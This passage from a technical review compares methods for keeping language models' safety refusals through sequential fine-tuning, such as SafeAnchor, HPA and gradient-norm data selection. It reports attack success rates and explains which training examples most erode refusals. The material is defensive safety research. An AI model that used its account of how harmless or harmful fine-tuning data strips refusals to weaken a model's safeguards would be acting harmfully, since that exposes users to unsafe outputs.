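The losses are the most useful column because they count the answers that training made worse. Unprotected full fine-tuning lost only 2%, so a protective method had almost no damage to prevent in this test. Adaptive SVD lost 4%, a difference of three or four answers on TRACE's 178 safety prompts, which is too few to show that either method is safer.

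## Protecting the parameters that carry safety

SafeAnchor, which Guo and colleagues published in April 2026, tries to protect the model's original refusals, which O-LoRA leaves unprotected. It estimates which directions in an adapter's parameters affect safe behaviour, then keeps each new task's training updates out of those directions. After three tasks, Llama-2-7B-Chat kept 93% of its starting safety score, compared with 74% for the best alternative tested. However, all the evidence comes from one team, and some of the published figures contradict each other.

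### How SafeAnchor works

1. Collect 500 safety examples, including harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers.
2. For each example, compute the gradient g of the log-probability of the correct answer with respect to an adapter's parameters. Average the products g gᵀ over all 500 examples to get the Fisher matrix F.
3. Find the eigenvectors of F and keep the largest, enough to account for 90% of the total. These are the safety directions.
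4. Train on the new task, but remove the part of each task gradient that lies along the safety directions. Relax this rule in layers where safety matters less.
5. Test the new checkpoint on 200 held-out HarmBench requests. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value, run 200 repair steps on a mixture of safety examples and task data, then test again. Allow one more block of repair steps if needed.
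6. Recompute the safety directions on the new checkpoint, merge them with the old ones, and start the next task.

For a direction u of length 1, uᵀFu is the average of (g · u)² over the safety examples. It is high when moving the parameters slightly along u would strongly change the probability of the right answers.

In Llama 2, each of Guo and colleagues' rank-16 adapters has 131,072 parameters, and about eight directions reached the 90% threshold. Ordinary training examples gave a nearly flat spectrum, with no small set of dominant directions. Storing eight directions for all 128 adapted matrices takes about 134 million numbers, or 270 megabytes at 16-bit precision.

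SafeAnchor also trains with an anchor loss, which penalises the model when its output probabilities on the 500 safety examples move away from those of the previous checkpoint. This is close to logit distillation, so SafeAnchor is partly a replay method and, like DER, needs a stored set of safety examples.

### One update by hand

Suppose an adapter has two parameters, and two safety examples give the gradients (1.6, 0) and (0.8, 0). Only the first entry of F is non-zero, and it equals (2.56 + 0.64) / 2 = 1.6. The safety direction is therefore (1, 0).

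If the task gradient is (3, 4), its part along the safety direction is (3, 0). Strict projection removes all of that part and leaves (0, 4). SafeAnchor adds a fraction α of it back, where

α = max(0, 1 − λ × trace of F)

With the default λ of 0.5, α is 1 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.2. The relaxed gradient is (0, 4) + 0.2 × (3, 0) = (0.6, 4). A layer whose trace is 2 or more gets strict projection, and a layer with a trace near zero gets almost no projection. The anchor loss then adds its own gradient, which SafeAnchor does not project.

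An eigenvector has no preferred sign, so the projection blocks movement both ways along a safety direction, including movement that would make the model safer. Any improvement in safety has to come from the anchor loss and the repair steps.

The optimiser may also weaken the protection. Guo and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. On the first step, it would turn (0.6, 4) into equal-sized updates to the two parameters, which undoes most of the projection. When a safety direction mixes several parameters, this rescaling can also make the update no longer orthogonal to that direction, even if the gradient was strictly projected. Projecting the final update instead of the gradient would avoid both problems.

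### SafeGrad and Safe LoRA as alternatives

Guo and colleagues compared SafeAnchor with seven methods, including two that also use projection but were designed for a single round of fine-tuning.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same projection rule as A-GEM, changing the task gradient only when it conflicts with the safety gradient. It then adds the safety gradient, which comes from matching the starting model's output probabilities. With a safety gradient of (1, 0), SafeGrad's projection would leave a task gradient of (3, 4) unchanged because the two agree, while strict SafeAnchor would cut it to (0, 4).

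SafeGrad was designed for fine-tuning on data that includes harmful examples. When up to a quarter of the task data were harmful, Gemma-3-4B gave harmful answers to at most 4.4% of requests, compared with up to 54.1% without protection. On harmless data, the average cosine similarity between the task and safety gradients was 0.02, so SafeGrad's projection removes little.

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is applied after training and needs no safety examples. It subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of its safety-trained version, such as Llama 2 from Llama 2 Chat, to get a matrix V for each layer. It then multiplies the adapter's update by VVᵀ/‖V‖, which gives more relative weight to the directions that alignment changed most. It does this only in the layers where the update differs most from its projected version. Safe LoRA therefore steers updates towards the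 directions it identifies as safety-related, whereas SafeAnchor steers them away from such directions. V also includes everything else that chat training changed, such as conversational style.

### Results after three tasks

The models trained on medicine, law and code in turn. Safety is the composite of refusal, truthfulness and bias, and the task score is the average over the three domains:

| Method | Llama 2: safety | Tasks | MMLU | Mistral: safety | Tasks | MMLU |
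|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 | 88.7 | 40.5 | 56.3 |
| Unprotected | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 | 39.2 | 65.3 | 54.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 55.1 |
| Safety Interleaving | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 | 61.2 | 63.1 | 55.3 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 | 45.1 | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.6 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 | 82.6 | 63.8 | 55.9 |

SafeAnchor was the safest method on both models, by almost 18 points on Llama 2 and 19 on Mistral. It lost 1.3 to 1.5 points of task performance, less than any other protective method, and kept slightly more general knowledge than unprotected training. Task order made little difference, with final safety scores between 83.9 and 85.2 across all six orders on Llama 2.

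The results under the optimised-string attack are the clearest evidence because they measure refusals alone. The SafeAnchor model refused 78.4% of harmful requests, compared with 54.6% for SafeGrad and 31.2% without protection. The attack used 20 optimisation steps instead of the standard 500, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The paper gives no figure for the starting model, so we can't tell how much of its resistance survived.

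SafeGrad's score is lower than earlier results would suggest. Its safety loss resembles DER's, and DER kept Llama-3's attack success rate at about its starting level over three tasks. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high as Yi and colleagues did, and they may not have retuned SafeGrad for it. They also did not test DER, which is simpler than SafeAnchor and uses much the same data, so it isn't clear that a developer needs the projection.

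### Which parts do the work

Guo and colleagues added the components one at a time on Llama 2:

| Training | Safety | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Find the safety directions but don't use them | 44.2 | 62.5 |
| Add strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relax the projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Add the anchor loss | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Add testing and repair (full SafeAnchor) | 85.2 | 61.4 |
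| Full method, but never update the directions | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Strict projection accounts for 36 of the 41.6 points gained but lowers task performance by 4.4 points. Relaxing the projection recovers more than half of that loss.

The relaxed version is also 2.8 points safer, even though it lets more of the task gradient into the safety directions. Guo and colleagues don't explain the gain, but strict projection may block some updates that help safety or force the model to make larger changes elsewhere.

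Small differences in the table mean little. Finding the safety directions can't by itself change the training, yet that row differs from unprotected training by 0.6 points. Allowing safety to fall by 15% before a repair gave 82.7, a point lower than the version with no repairs.

SafeAnchor doesn't depend heavily on the number of safety examples. With 100 examples instead of 500, its safety score was 83.1, still well above every alternative. Protecting enough directions to cover 95% of the total instead of 90% raised safety by 0.7 points and lowered task performance by 1.6.

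### Five tasks, and the cost of training

With SafeAnchor, the model's safety score fell to 83.4 after finance was added to the sequence and to 81.6 after science, the fifth task. SafeGrad's score after five tasks was 54.3. SafeAnchor slows the loss of safety but doesn't stop it. The score fell by 1.8 or 1.9 points with each of the last three tasks, and at that rate, it would be about 73 after ten.

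Repairs start whenever the refusal rate drops by more than 5% of its starting value, so they should prevent a steady fall in refusals. If they worked as intended, refusals account for at most about 5 of the 29.4 points that the composite's three parts lost in total over five tasks. The other 24 or so would then have come from truthfulness and bias, which the repair test doesn't check.

The method takes about 1.3 times as long as ordinary LoRA training. One run of three tasks took 7 hours and 47 minutes on two A100 GPUs. Finding the directions took 12 minutes per task, and the projection added 18% to each training step. Most of that extra time is software overhead, not arithmetic, so a better implementation could reduce it.

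### Problems with the evidence

Guo and colleagues tested only two models, both with about 7 billion parameters. They cite evidence that larger models revert more readily to their pre-training behaviour, so the results may not hold at larger scales.

The composite score of 85.2 is also a weakness, because it is consistent with a refusal rate anywhere from 55.6% to 100%. The attack results suggest the true rate is towards the upper end. The lack of an over-refusal test matters here because the anchor loss and the repairs both train on safety examples.

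The repair records also contain figures that one test could not produce. Guo and colleagues report that the single repair after the legal task raised the refusal rate from 86.4% to 88.7%, but a rate measured on 200 requests must be a multiple of 0.5%. These figures would make sense only as averages over repeated tests, which they don't mention.

The figures can't be composite scores either. After the code task, two of the five runs needed repairs and averaged 89.0 afterwards. The other three must have stayed above the 86.83 threshold, so the five runs would average at least 87.7, but the reported composite is 85.2.

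The five-task table lists SafeAnchor's task score as 61.4 after each of the first three tasks. This is apparently the same error as in the unprotected model's row, so we can't tell from the table how well the model learned each task as it arrived.

Guo and colleagues have released their code, which would make replication fairly easy. Two later papers discuss SafeAnchor but don't test it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe it as a combination of replay, projection and anchoring, and Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, leave it out of their comparison of eight protective methods.

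### Does safety have its own directions?

SafeAnchor assumes that a small set of directions carries safety and that tasks mostly don't require them. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) supports this for safety training with LoRA, which changed the model in a few directions largely orthogonal to those the original weights act in. That result covers only safety added as an adapter, and a released model's built-in refusals may be less separate.

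Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found the opposite in five Llama and Qwen models. They trained the models on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change that lay along the main directions of the original safety training. Harmful answers and maths accuracy fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as fast and lowered maths accuracy less.

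SafeAnchor's ablation seems to conflict with this, because strict projection recovered 75% of the lost safety and sacrificed only 18% of the gain on tasks. But Ponkshe and colleagues used the directions in which safety training had moved the weights, while SafeAnchor uses the directions in which changing the weights most affects safe answers. Ponkshe and colleagues also removed the directions once, after training on partly harmful data, whereas SafeAnchor projects at every training step and was tested only on harmless tasks.

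This kind of protection may fail when the training data include harmful examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested SaLoRA, which keeps adapters orthogonal to safety-related features. After harmless fine-tuning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. When 5% of the training data were harmful, the attack success rate was 84% with SaLoRA and 94–96% with ordinary LoRA.

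Even if safety directions exist, they may move. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, model what happens when a task gradient g starts out orthogonal to them. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by about

−t g + (t²/2) ∇g g

where ∇g describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first term has no part along the safety directions, but the second can. Movement along them then grows with t², and the safety loss, which depends on the square of that movement, grows with t⁴. Early in training, doubling the time would multiply the damage by 16.

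SafeAnchor stops this movement along a fixed set of directions by projecting every gradient. But the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change, and SafeAnchor recomputes them only between tasks, after about 938 updates. In its ablation, safety fell by 5.1 points when the directions were never updated, which fits this account. Springer and colleagues' test of the theory is less helpful here, because their measure of overlap with the safety directions mostly distinguished dangerous datasets from safe ones under full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA.

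The choice of layers may matter too. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that harmless fine-tuning concentrates safety sensitivity in the late MLP modules, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Guo and colleagues adapted and protected only attention matrices, so SafeAnchor has not been tested when the MLP modules are trained too.

### Restoring safety-related weights in vision-language models

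Harmonious Parameter Adaptation (HPA) repairs the weights after each task instead of constraining the training. Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*, designed it for models that take images as well as text, and presented it at the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision. After ordinary LoRA training on a task, they merge the adapter into the weights and compare each matrix with its version from before the task:

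1. Score every weight for safety by dividing the square of its change by a term that is small when the model relies heavily on that input for safety examples. Do the same with task examples to get a task score.
2. Average both scores over each column of the matrix. The highest-scoring columns on each measure are "safety-focused" or "task-focused", and some are both.
3. Restore the old values of 5% to 15% of the columns, with the larger share in early layers. Start with columns that matter only for safety. Fill the remaining places with columns that matter for both, choosing those with the highest value of (safety score − α × task score), where α is between 0.4 and 0.8.
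4. In the other columns, keep the new values but remove the part of the update that is a scaled copy of the old matrix.

The orthogonality constraint in the last step is weak because it removes only one direction per matrix. This stops the update from scaling the whole old matrix up or down but allows every other change, so an update can satisfy the constraint and still overwrite what the model learned from earlier tasks.

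Wang, Che and colleagues used LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, and gave it safety training first. It then learned six tasks in turn, which were driving scenes, image classification, photo captions, stock charts, science questions and reading text in images. Their safety measure averages the attack success rates on three test sets, two from VLGuard and one called Ch3EF. They ran the sequence once with clean data and once with 0.1% harmful examples, roughly ten per task:

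| Method | Clean data: harmful answers | Task score | 0.1% harmful data: harmful answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 42.56 | 65.68 | 58.22 | 66.69 |
| Safe Delta | 5.02 | 73.32 | 24.26 | 73.20 |
| HPA | 4.75 | 75.73 | 7.22 | 76.62 |

The starting model's rate was 2.86%. Safe Delta, a method for text-only models, chooses which parts of the weight change to keep and corrects for the remaining safety loss. On clean data, HPA gave only about four fewer harmful answers than Safe Delta across 1,487 test prompts. HPA's advantage was larger when the data contained a few harmful examples.

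On clean data, nearly all of HPA's lead over Safe Delta in task scores came from image classification, where HPA scored 60.5% and Safe Delta 46.4%. HPA did slightly worse than Safe Delta on the last three tasks. Protection can also reduce task performance. In a different task order, unprotected training averaged 85.2 and HPA 79.5, but HPA's rate of harmful answers was 7.4%, compared with 62.5% for unprotected training.

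In the ablation on data with harmful examples, the simplest part of the method protected safety best. Restoring only the columns with the highest safety scores cut the rate of harmful answers from 58.2% to 6.0%. The complete method cut it to 7.2%, with a task score 3.1 points higher. Restoring old weights also reduces ordinary forgetting, so task scores rose too.

HPA needs very little safety data. Wang, Che and colleagues used eight harmful image-and-request pairs, with the safety-trained model's own refusals as the answers, so a developer who has only the released weights could do the same.

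The safety tests are fairly similar to the safety training data, because VLGuard supplied some of that data and two of the three test sets. On Ch3EF, the only test set from a separate source, harmful answers rose from 6.4% to 9.2% after training on clean data and to 14.6% when the training data included harmful examples. Wang, Che and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

Restoring columns works only to the extent that columns separate safety from everything else. Kim and colleagues tested this on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B by freezing its most safety-relevant weights during one round of fine-tuning. The attack success rate, averaged over direct requests and three jailbreak methods, was 53.8% with nothing frozen, 34.0% with 10% of the weights frozen and 18.4% with 50% frozen. Their method, WSR-Tune, first rewrites each matrix in coordinates based on the model's activations on safety examples.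 Freezing 10% of the weights in those coordinates lowered the rate to 14.7%.

The advantage was smaller on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the rate was 6.9% in the new coordinates and 9.2% in the old ones, and maths accuracy was 1.4 points lower. HPA's good results with 5% to 15% of columns may also be partly due to timing, because it chooses the columns after training, when the weight changes are known.

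### Running out of free directions

Later tasks can't use protected directions, so a long sequence of tasks could in principle leave the model unable to learn. With O-LoRA, the protected set grows with each task. A Llama-2-7B attention matrix has 4,096 outputs, so it has room for at most 256 strictly orthogonal adapters of rank 16.

SafeAnchor protects about 8 of 131,072 directions in each adapter. Even if every task added eight new directions, filling the space would take 16,384 tasks. A set of 500 examples can yield at most 500 directions, because each example contributes only one gradient.

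Counting the unprotected directions overestimates the room left for learning, however, because some directions are far more useful than others. If task gradients pointed in random directions, protecting 8 out of 131,072 would remove about 0.006% of their squared length and have no noticeable effect on task performance. Strict projection lowered task performance by 4.4 points, so the tasks probably rely on some of the same directions as safety. Learning could therefore become difficult long before all the directions were protected.

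A developer could watch for this by recording how much of each task gradient the projection removes. In the example above, strict projection removes 9 of the gradient's 25 units of squared length, or 36%. If that share rose from task to task, the model would be running short of useful free directions. Guo and colleagues don't report this share, but they do report that SafeAnchor's average task score after five tasks was 58.9, compared with 57.8 for unprotected training, so there was no sign of the problem by then.

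SafeAnchor also prevents the protected set from growing. After each task, it combines the old and new directions and keeps just enough to account for 90% of the total. Guo and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.91 between old directions and their new counterparts after the first task. At that cosine, a single direction between the two accounts for (1 + 0.91) / 2, or 95.5%, of the pair, so eight old and eight new directions reduce to eight. The number would start to grow only if the cosine fell below 0.8.

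The drawback is that the protected directions gradually move away from the original ones. After three tasks, their average cosine with the starting directions was 0.82. Guo and colleagues cite these measurements as evidence that the free space lasts for five tasks, but the measurements stop after the third.

SafeAnchor starts a new adapter for each task. Because the layer computes with BA, a direction in the parameters of B has a meaning only together with A, so merging old and new directions makes sense only if every adapter starts from the same A. Guo and colleagues don't say whether theirs did, although cosines as high as 0.91 would be very unlikely otherwise.

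Over a long sequence, drift may be a bigger problem than lack of space. SafeAnchor's anchor loss compares the model with the previous checkpoint, and HPA restores columns from it, so any safety lost during one task becomes part of the standard for the next. Using the starting model as the reference throughout, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did with DER, would prevent this.

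## Filtering the training examples that cause most safety loss

SafeAnchor and HPA both need a set of safety examples, but the method of Bach and colleagues does not. They estimate how strongly each task example would change the model's weights, then train only on examples with a moderate effect. Over four tasks, this cut the attack success rate by more than half on all three models they tested. However, between a fifth and a half of that gain came from training on fewer examples, regardless of which ones were removed, and the evidence for their explanation is weak.

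### What a large gradient means

An example's gradient gives the direction of weight change that increases the loss on that example fastest, and its size is the rate of that increase. Bach and colleagues use only the size, the norm G = ‖∇L(x, y)‖ for a prompt x and target answer y.

The size of a training example's gradient depends largely on how unlikely the model finds the target answer. If the model assigns the correct next token a probability p, the loss −ln p has a gradient of p − 1 with respect to that token's logit. The size of this gradient is therefore 0.1 when p is 0.9, and 0.99 when p is 0.01.

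Short answers tend to produce large gradients because chat models rarely write them. Asked whether a whale is a fish or a mammal, a model will probably start a full sentence, so it gives the bare answer "Mammal" a low probability. A long answer may open with an equally unlikely word, but its later words are easier to predict, and training software usually averages the loss over all the tokens. Suppose p, the probability the model gives a token, is 0.01 for the first token and 0.9 for each later one. The average push, 1 − p, is then about 0.55 for a two-token answer and 0.11 for a 100-token answer.

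*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) supports this account. In its experiments, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless database queries and dialogue summaries produced the largest gradients on the first few tokens of the answers. Refusals also start in those positions, so large changes to how the model begins its answers can easily damage its refusals.

Bach and colleagues sorted 10,000 examples from Dolly, a public set of general instructions, into three groups by the size of their gradients on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

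| | Low gradient | Near the median | High gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient norm | 1.35 | 3.89 | 16.77 |
| Average loss per token | 1.67 | 2.33 | 5.23 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 201.7 | 54.6 | 11.5 |

A loss of 5.23 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.5% per token, compared with 10% for the middle group. Classification and questions about a supplied passage made up 43.8% of the high-gradient group, compared with 25% of Dolly by Bach and colleagues' count. Short-answer tasks are therefore over-represented in the group but don't account for most of it, although Bach and colleagues describe it as dominated by them.

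### The selection algorithm

For each batch of training examples, the method does the following:

1. Compute the loss on every example.
2. Drop examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch average. This removes about a third of them, including examples the model already knows and outliers such as garbled text.
3. Compute the gradient norm of each remaining example.
4. Find the median norm.
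5. Train on the examples closest to the median, up to 20% of the original batch.

Suppose a batch of ten has losses of 0.2, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 3.0 and 7.0. The average is 2.24 and the standard deviation is 1.76, so the filter drops the examples with losses of 0.2 and 7.0. If the other eight have gradient norms of 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 15, the median is 3.5, and the model trains on the examples with norms of 3 and 4.

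The algorithm has two weaknesses when tasks are trained in sequence. It measures gradients on the current model rather than the starting one, so once the model has adapted to terse answers, their gradients no longer stand out. It also compares examples only with others in the same batch. If a task consists entirely of multiple-choice questions, the median example is a short answer, and the method trains on it.

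### One round of fine-tuning

Bach and colleagues first tested the idea on a single task. They measured every gradient once, on the starting model, and fine-tuned on 3,000 of Dolly's 15,000 examples, chosen in three different ways. The figures are attack success rates on AdvBench:

| Model | Before training | High gradient | Random | Near the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1 | 18.4 | 12.7 | 5.8 |
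| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 15.1 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

The three choices ranked in the same order by VISAGE score, which estimates how far a model's weights can move before the model becomes unsafe. AdvBench has 520 requests, so the gap between 5.8% and 12.7% is about 36 harmful answers, which is too many to attribute to the choice of requests. However, the table has no figures for repeated training runs.

Training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved even more safety. In the four-task sequence described below, it gave attack success rates 1.8 to 5.0 points lower than training on examples near the median, but it also lowered average task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Bach and colleagues recommend the median as a default and the smallest gradients for uses where safety matters most. The trade-off makes sense because training on answers close to what the model would have written anyway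 changes it little, so it loses less safety but also learns less about the task.

### Four tasks in a row

The main experiment used rank-32 adapters and the same four-task sequence as the O-LoRA comparison, starting with Dolly. The table gives the AdvBench attack success rate (ASR) and task accuracy, both averaged over checkpoints and three seeds. KL is a penalty for moving away from the starting model's output probabilities.

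| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR | Tasks | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | Tasks | Qwen3-4B: ASR | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 36.7 ± 13.6 | 59.1 | 44.2 ± 22.5 | 46.5 | 16.6 ± 7.7 | 54.2 |
| Random selection | 31.1 ± 14.3 | 58.9 | 31.9 ± 23.3 | 46.8 | 11.8 ± 5.8 | 55.0 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 ± 13.4 | 61.0 | 43.6 ± 21.6 | 46.4 | 17.8 ± 7.0 | 54.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 ± 6.7 | 59.5 | 40.2 ± 11.8 | 46.2 | 14.1 ± 3.1 | 55.0 |
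| Median selection | 10.2 ± 7.1 | 60.9 | 18.3 ± 17.3 | 46.4 | 6.0 ± 5.4 | 58.1 |

Median selection had the lowest average rate on every model, slightly below O-LoRA's. On Llama-3.1, the spreads are too wide to tell the two methods apart. Median selection also protected Llama-3.1 only partially, since the model's average rate was almost six times its starting rate of 3.2%.

Random selection is the most important comparison because it shows how much of the gain comes from using less data. Random selection accounted for 21% of the improvement on Qwen2.5, 47% on Llama-3.1 and 45% on Qwen3. On HarmBench, where Bach and colleagues tested only Llama-3.1, the rate fell from 27.8% to 17.2% with random selection and to 5.0% with median selection. When they replaced Dolly with Alpaca on Qwen2.5, the AdvBench rate fell from 39.8% to 19.0% with random selection and to 10.4% with median selection. A developer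 may therefore get much of the benefit by training on less data, without a method for choosing which examples to keep.

The loss filter may account for much of the rest. On Qwen3, Bach and colleagues varied the share of each batch they kept. The attack success rate was 2.7% when they kept 10%, 6.0% at 20%, 5.5% at 40% and 6.6% at 60%. Only about 68% of examples survive the loss filter, so keeping 60% of the batch means keeping nearly all the survivors, whatever their gradients. Yet the attack success rate at 60% was far below the 11.8% for random selection. High-gradient examples also have high losses, so the loss filter probably removes many of them. Using the loss filter alone would take much less compute, since it needs no gradients for individual examples, but Bach and colleagues did not test this.

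The task averages do not show that models learn new tasks slightly less well with median selection. Just after maths training, Qwen3 solved 69.9% of the problems with median selection and 76.6% without protection. By the end of the sequence, it solved 61.8% with median selection and 40.4% without protection. Scores on medical questions just after medical training were 1.8 to 4.3 points lower with median selection on all three models. Because models also forget less with median selection, the method suits a long sequence of tasks better than a single task.

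In two other task orders on Llama-3.1, attack success rates were 1.0% and 0.8% with median selection, compared with 7.8% and 15.5% with random selection. Bach and colleagues put Dolly first in all three orders to make the models refuse less. They did not measure over-refusal, so some of the low attack success rates could come from models that remained too cautious.

The method trains on a fifth of the examples but takes longer than ordinary training, because it needs a separate gradient for each candidate example. One pass through Dolly took 21.6 minutes on an H100 GPU, compared with 14.4 minutes without selection. Bach and colleagues put the overhead at 51%. Computing gradients only for the adapter's parameters would reduce this overhead.

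### Why the usual remedies did less

The KL penalty made almost no difference on any model. It doesn't use safety data, so it can keep the model's outputs steady on ordinary task prompts while the model's answers to harmful requests change. Learning without Forgetting has the same limitation, yet it kept attack success rates below 5% after one harmless task in the replay experiments by Alssum and colleagues. The two penalties act on different parts of the model and may differ in strength, so the KL result is weak evidence against penalties in general.

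EWC's results varied by model. On Llama-3.1, it slightly lowered the AdvBench rate, from 44.2% to 40.2%, although Bach and colleagues cite these figures when they write that it "notably worsens safety." The HarmBench rate was higher with EWC, at 31.0% compared with 27.8% without it, which fits their claim, but the difference is smaller than EWC's spread of 6.7 points. On Qwen2.5, EWC halved the AdvBench rate.

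Gradient clipping scales an update down when its norm exceeds a limit. The unprotected Qwen2.5 runs already used a limit of 1.0. Lowering the limit to 0.5 cut the attack success rate from 36.7% to 31.2%, and lowering it to 0.1 cut the rate to 32.4%. Bach and colleagues conclude that the safety loss comes from which examples the model sees, not from the size of the updates.

Clipping is a poor test of that claim for two reasons. Bach and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales gradients and so cancels much of the effect of scaling them all down. Clipping also normally applies to the whole batch, so it doesn't change the update's direction. If a high-gradient example has the gradient (16, 0) and an ordinary one has (0, 4), their average is (8, 2). Clipping that average to a norm of 1 gives (0.97, 0.24), so the high-gradient example still dominates. Clipping each example's gradient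 to 1 before averaging would give (0.5, 0.5). That test would better separate the size of an example's gradient from its content, but Bach and colleagues don't report it.

### Do these examples pull the model back?

Bach and colleagues explain their results with an earlier theory called elasticity, which holds that further training tends to pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour because its pretraining data vastly outnumber its safety data. They propose that high-gradient examples have the strongest effect because on these examples the aligned model's answers differ most from the target.

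To test this, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from each fine-tuned model to the pretrained model and to the safety-trained one. Smaller numbers mean more similar outputs:

| Model | Training examples | Distance to pretrained | Distance to safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | High gradient | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| | Near the median | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | High gradient | 0.51 | 0.14 |
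| | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| | Near the median | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on high-gradient examples left both models closer to their pretrained versions and further from their safety-trained ones, as the theory predicts. But this doesn't show that the shift caused the loss of refusals. Short answers could make a chat model write less like a chat model in general, while its refusals weaken for another reason.

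The evidence from gradient directions is much weaker. Bach and colleagues defined a reversion direction, the pretrained weights minus the safety-trained weights, and compared it with the gradients of 500 Dolly examples. They used only the 1,000 parameters in each group that safety training had changed most. In one part of Qwen2.5's last layer, the average cosine was 0.119 for high-gradient examples and 0.104 for those near the median. In Llama-3.1's last MLP module, the averages were 0.104 and 0.102. Middle layers showed no effect. The paper reports the Qwen figures for the 7-billion-parameter model in its main text but for the 1.5-billion-parameter model in its appendix.

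The sign of the cosines is a more serious problem. A training step subtracts the gradient, so a gradient that points towards the pretrained weights moves the model away from them. Unless Bach and colleagues reversed a sign without showing it in their formulas, these positive cosines contradict their explanation. They call the analysis preliminary. Their method uses only the size of the gradient, so it could work even if the explanation is wrong.

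### Size or direction

Other filters select examples by the direction in which they change the model rather than the size of the change. These filters need some safety data, and their results conflict with the short-answer explanation.

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and used the average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of answer as a compliance direction. It then ranked training examples by how much further along that direction each answer lies than the answer the model would have written. On Dolly, the riskiest examples had much longer answers than the safest and were mostly open questions and brainstorming. The safest were mostly classification and questions about a passage, which are over-represented among the high-gradient examples.

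This contradiction is hard to dismiss because both studies used Dolly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. After training on DataShield's 1,000 riskiest examples, Llama-3.1 answered 85.0% of HarmBench requests harmfully, compared with 1.5% after the 1,000 safest and 13.0% after a random 1,000. The learning rate was five times as high as in the single-task test by Bach and colleagues, so the total amount of new text may have mattered more than a few surprising tokens. The riskiest examples also included a willing answer to a child who wanted to fake a fever and skip school, and a few examples like that could directly teach the model to comply.

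Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's internal representations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model had become more likely to comply. This fits Qi and colleagues' second explanation, that training on helpful answers conflicts with harmlessness, better than the idea that the model returns to its pretrained state.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, compared size and direction more directly. They ranked examples with several scores, split each ranking into five groups of 1,000 and fine-tuned a model on each group. A score based mainly on gradient size never ranked the groups correctly in their main test. On Qwen3-8B with Alpaca, fine-tuning on the group it rated riskiest gave an attack success rate of 2.9%, compared with 25.8% for the group it rated safest. The score includes a term for answer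 length, so it isn't quite the measure Bach and colleagues used.

Their own score, SQSD, compares each example's update with one direction learned from harmful answers and another learned from safety training. It ranked the groups correctly in 10 of 12 settings. Without scaling each update to the same size, it favoured short answers and the ranking failed. They sometimes chose a different reference checkpoint when the first failed to predict the results, so 10 of 12 probably overstates the score's accuracy.

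Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, applied a direction-based filter to Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. Under the optimised-string attack, the success rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0% on a small Qwen model and from 11.7% to 7.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a random 20% instead gave 52.0% and 9.7%, respectively. The removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 main subsets. Over-refusal stayed about the same on both models. Computing the gradients took an hour on eight H100 GPUs because the team used only the last four layers of a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

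None of the three direction-based studies trained a model on a sequence of tasks, and even after one task, filtering left a lot of safety loss. Llama-3.1's attack success rate on HarmBench was 9.5% before training and 80.0% after training on 10,000 Dolly examples. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues removed the riskiest fifth of those examples, the rate after training was 37.5%.

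## Keeping general instruction following

Fine-tuning on narrow tasks can also weaken a model's ability to follow everyday instructions, such as drafting an email in a given style. Much of the loss is in the form of the answers. Replaying the starting model's answers to general instructions prevented most of the loss in one round of training. Three teams published relevant replay methods in 2026, but none measured safety, so the link between instruction following and safety is largely inferred.

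### What the model stops doing

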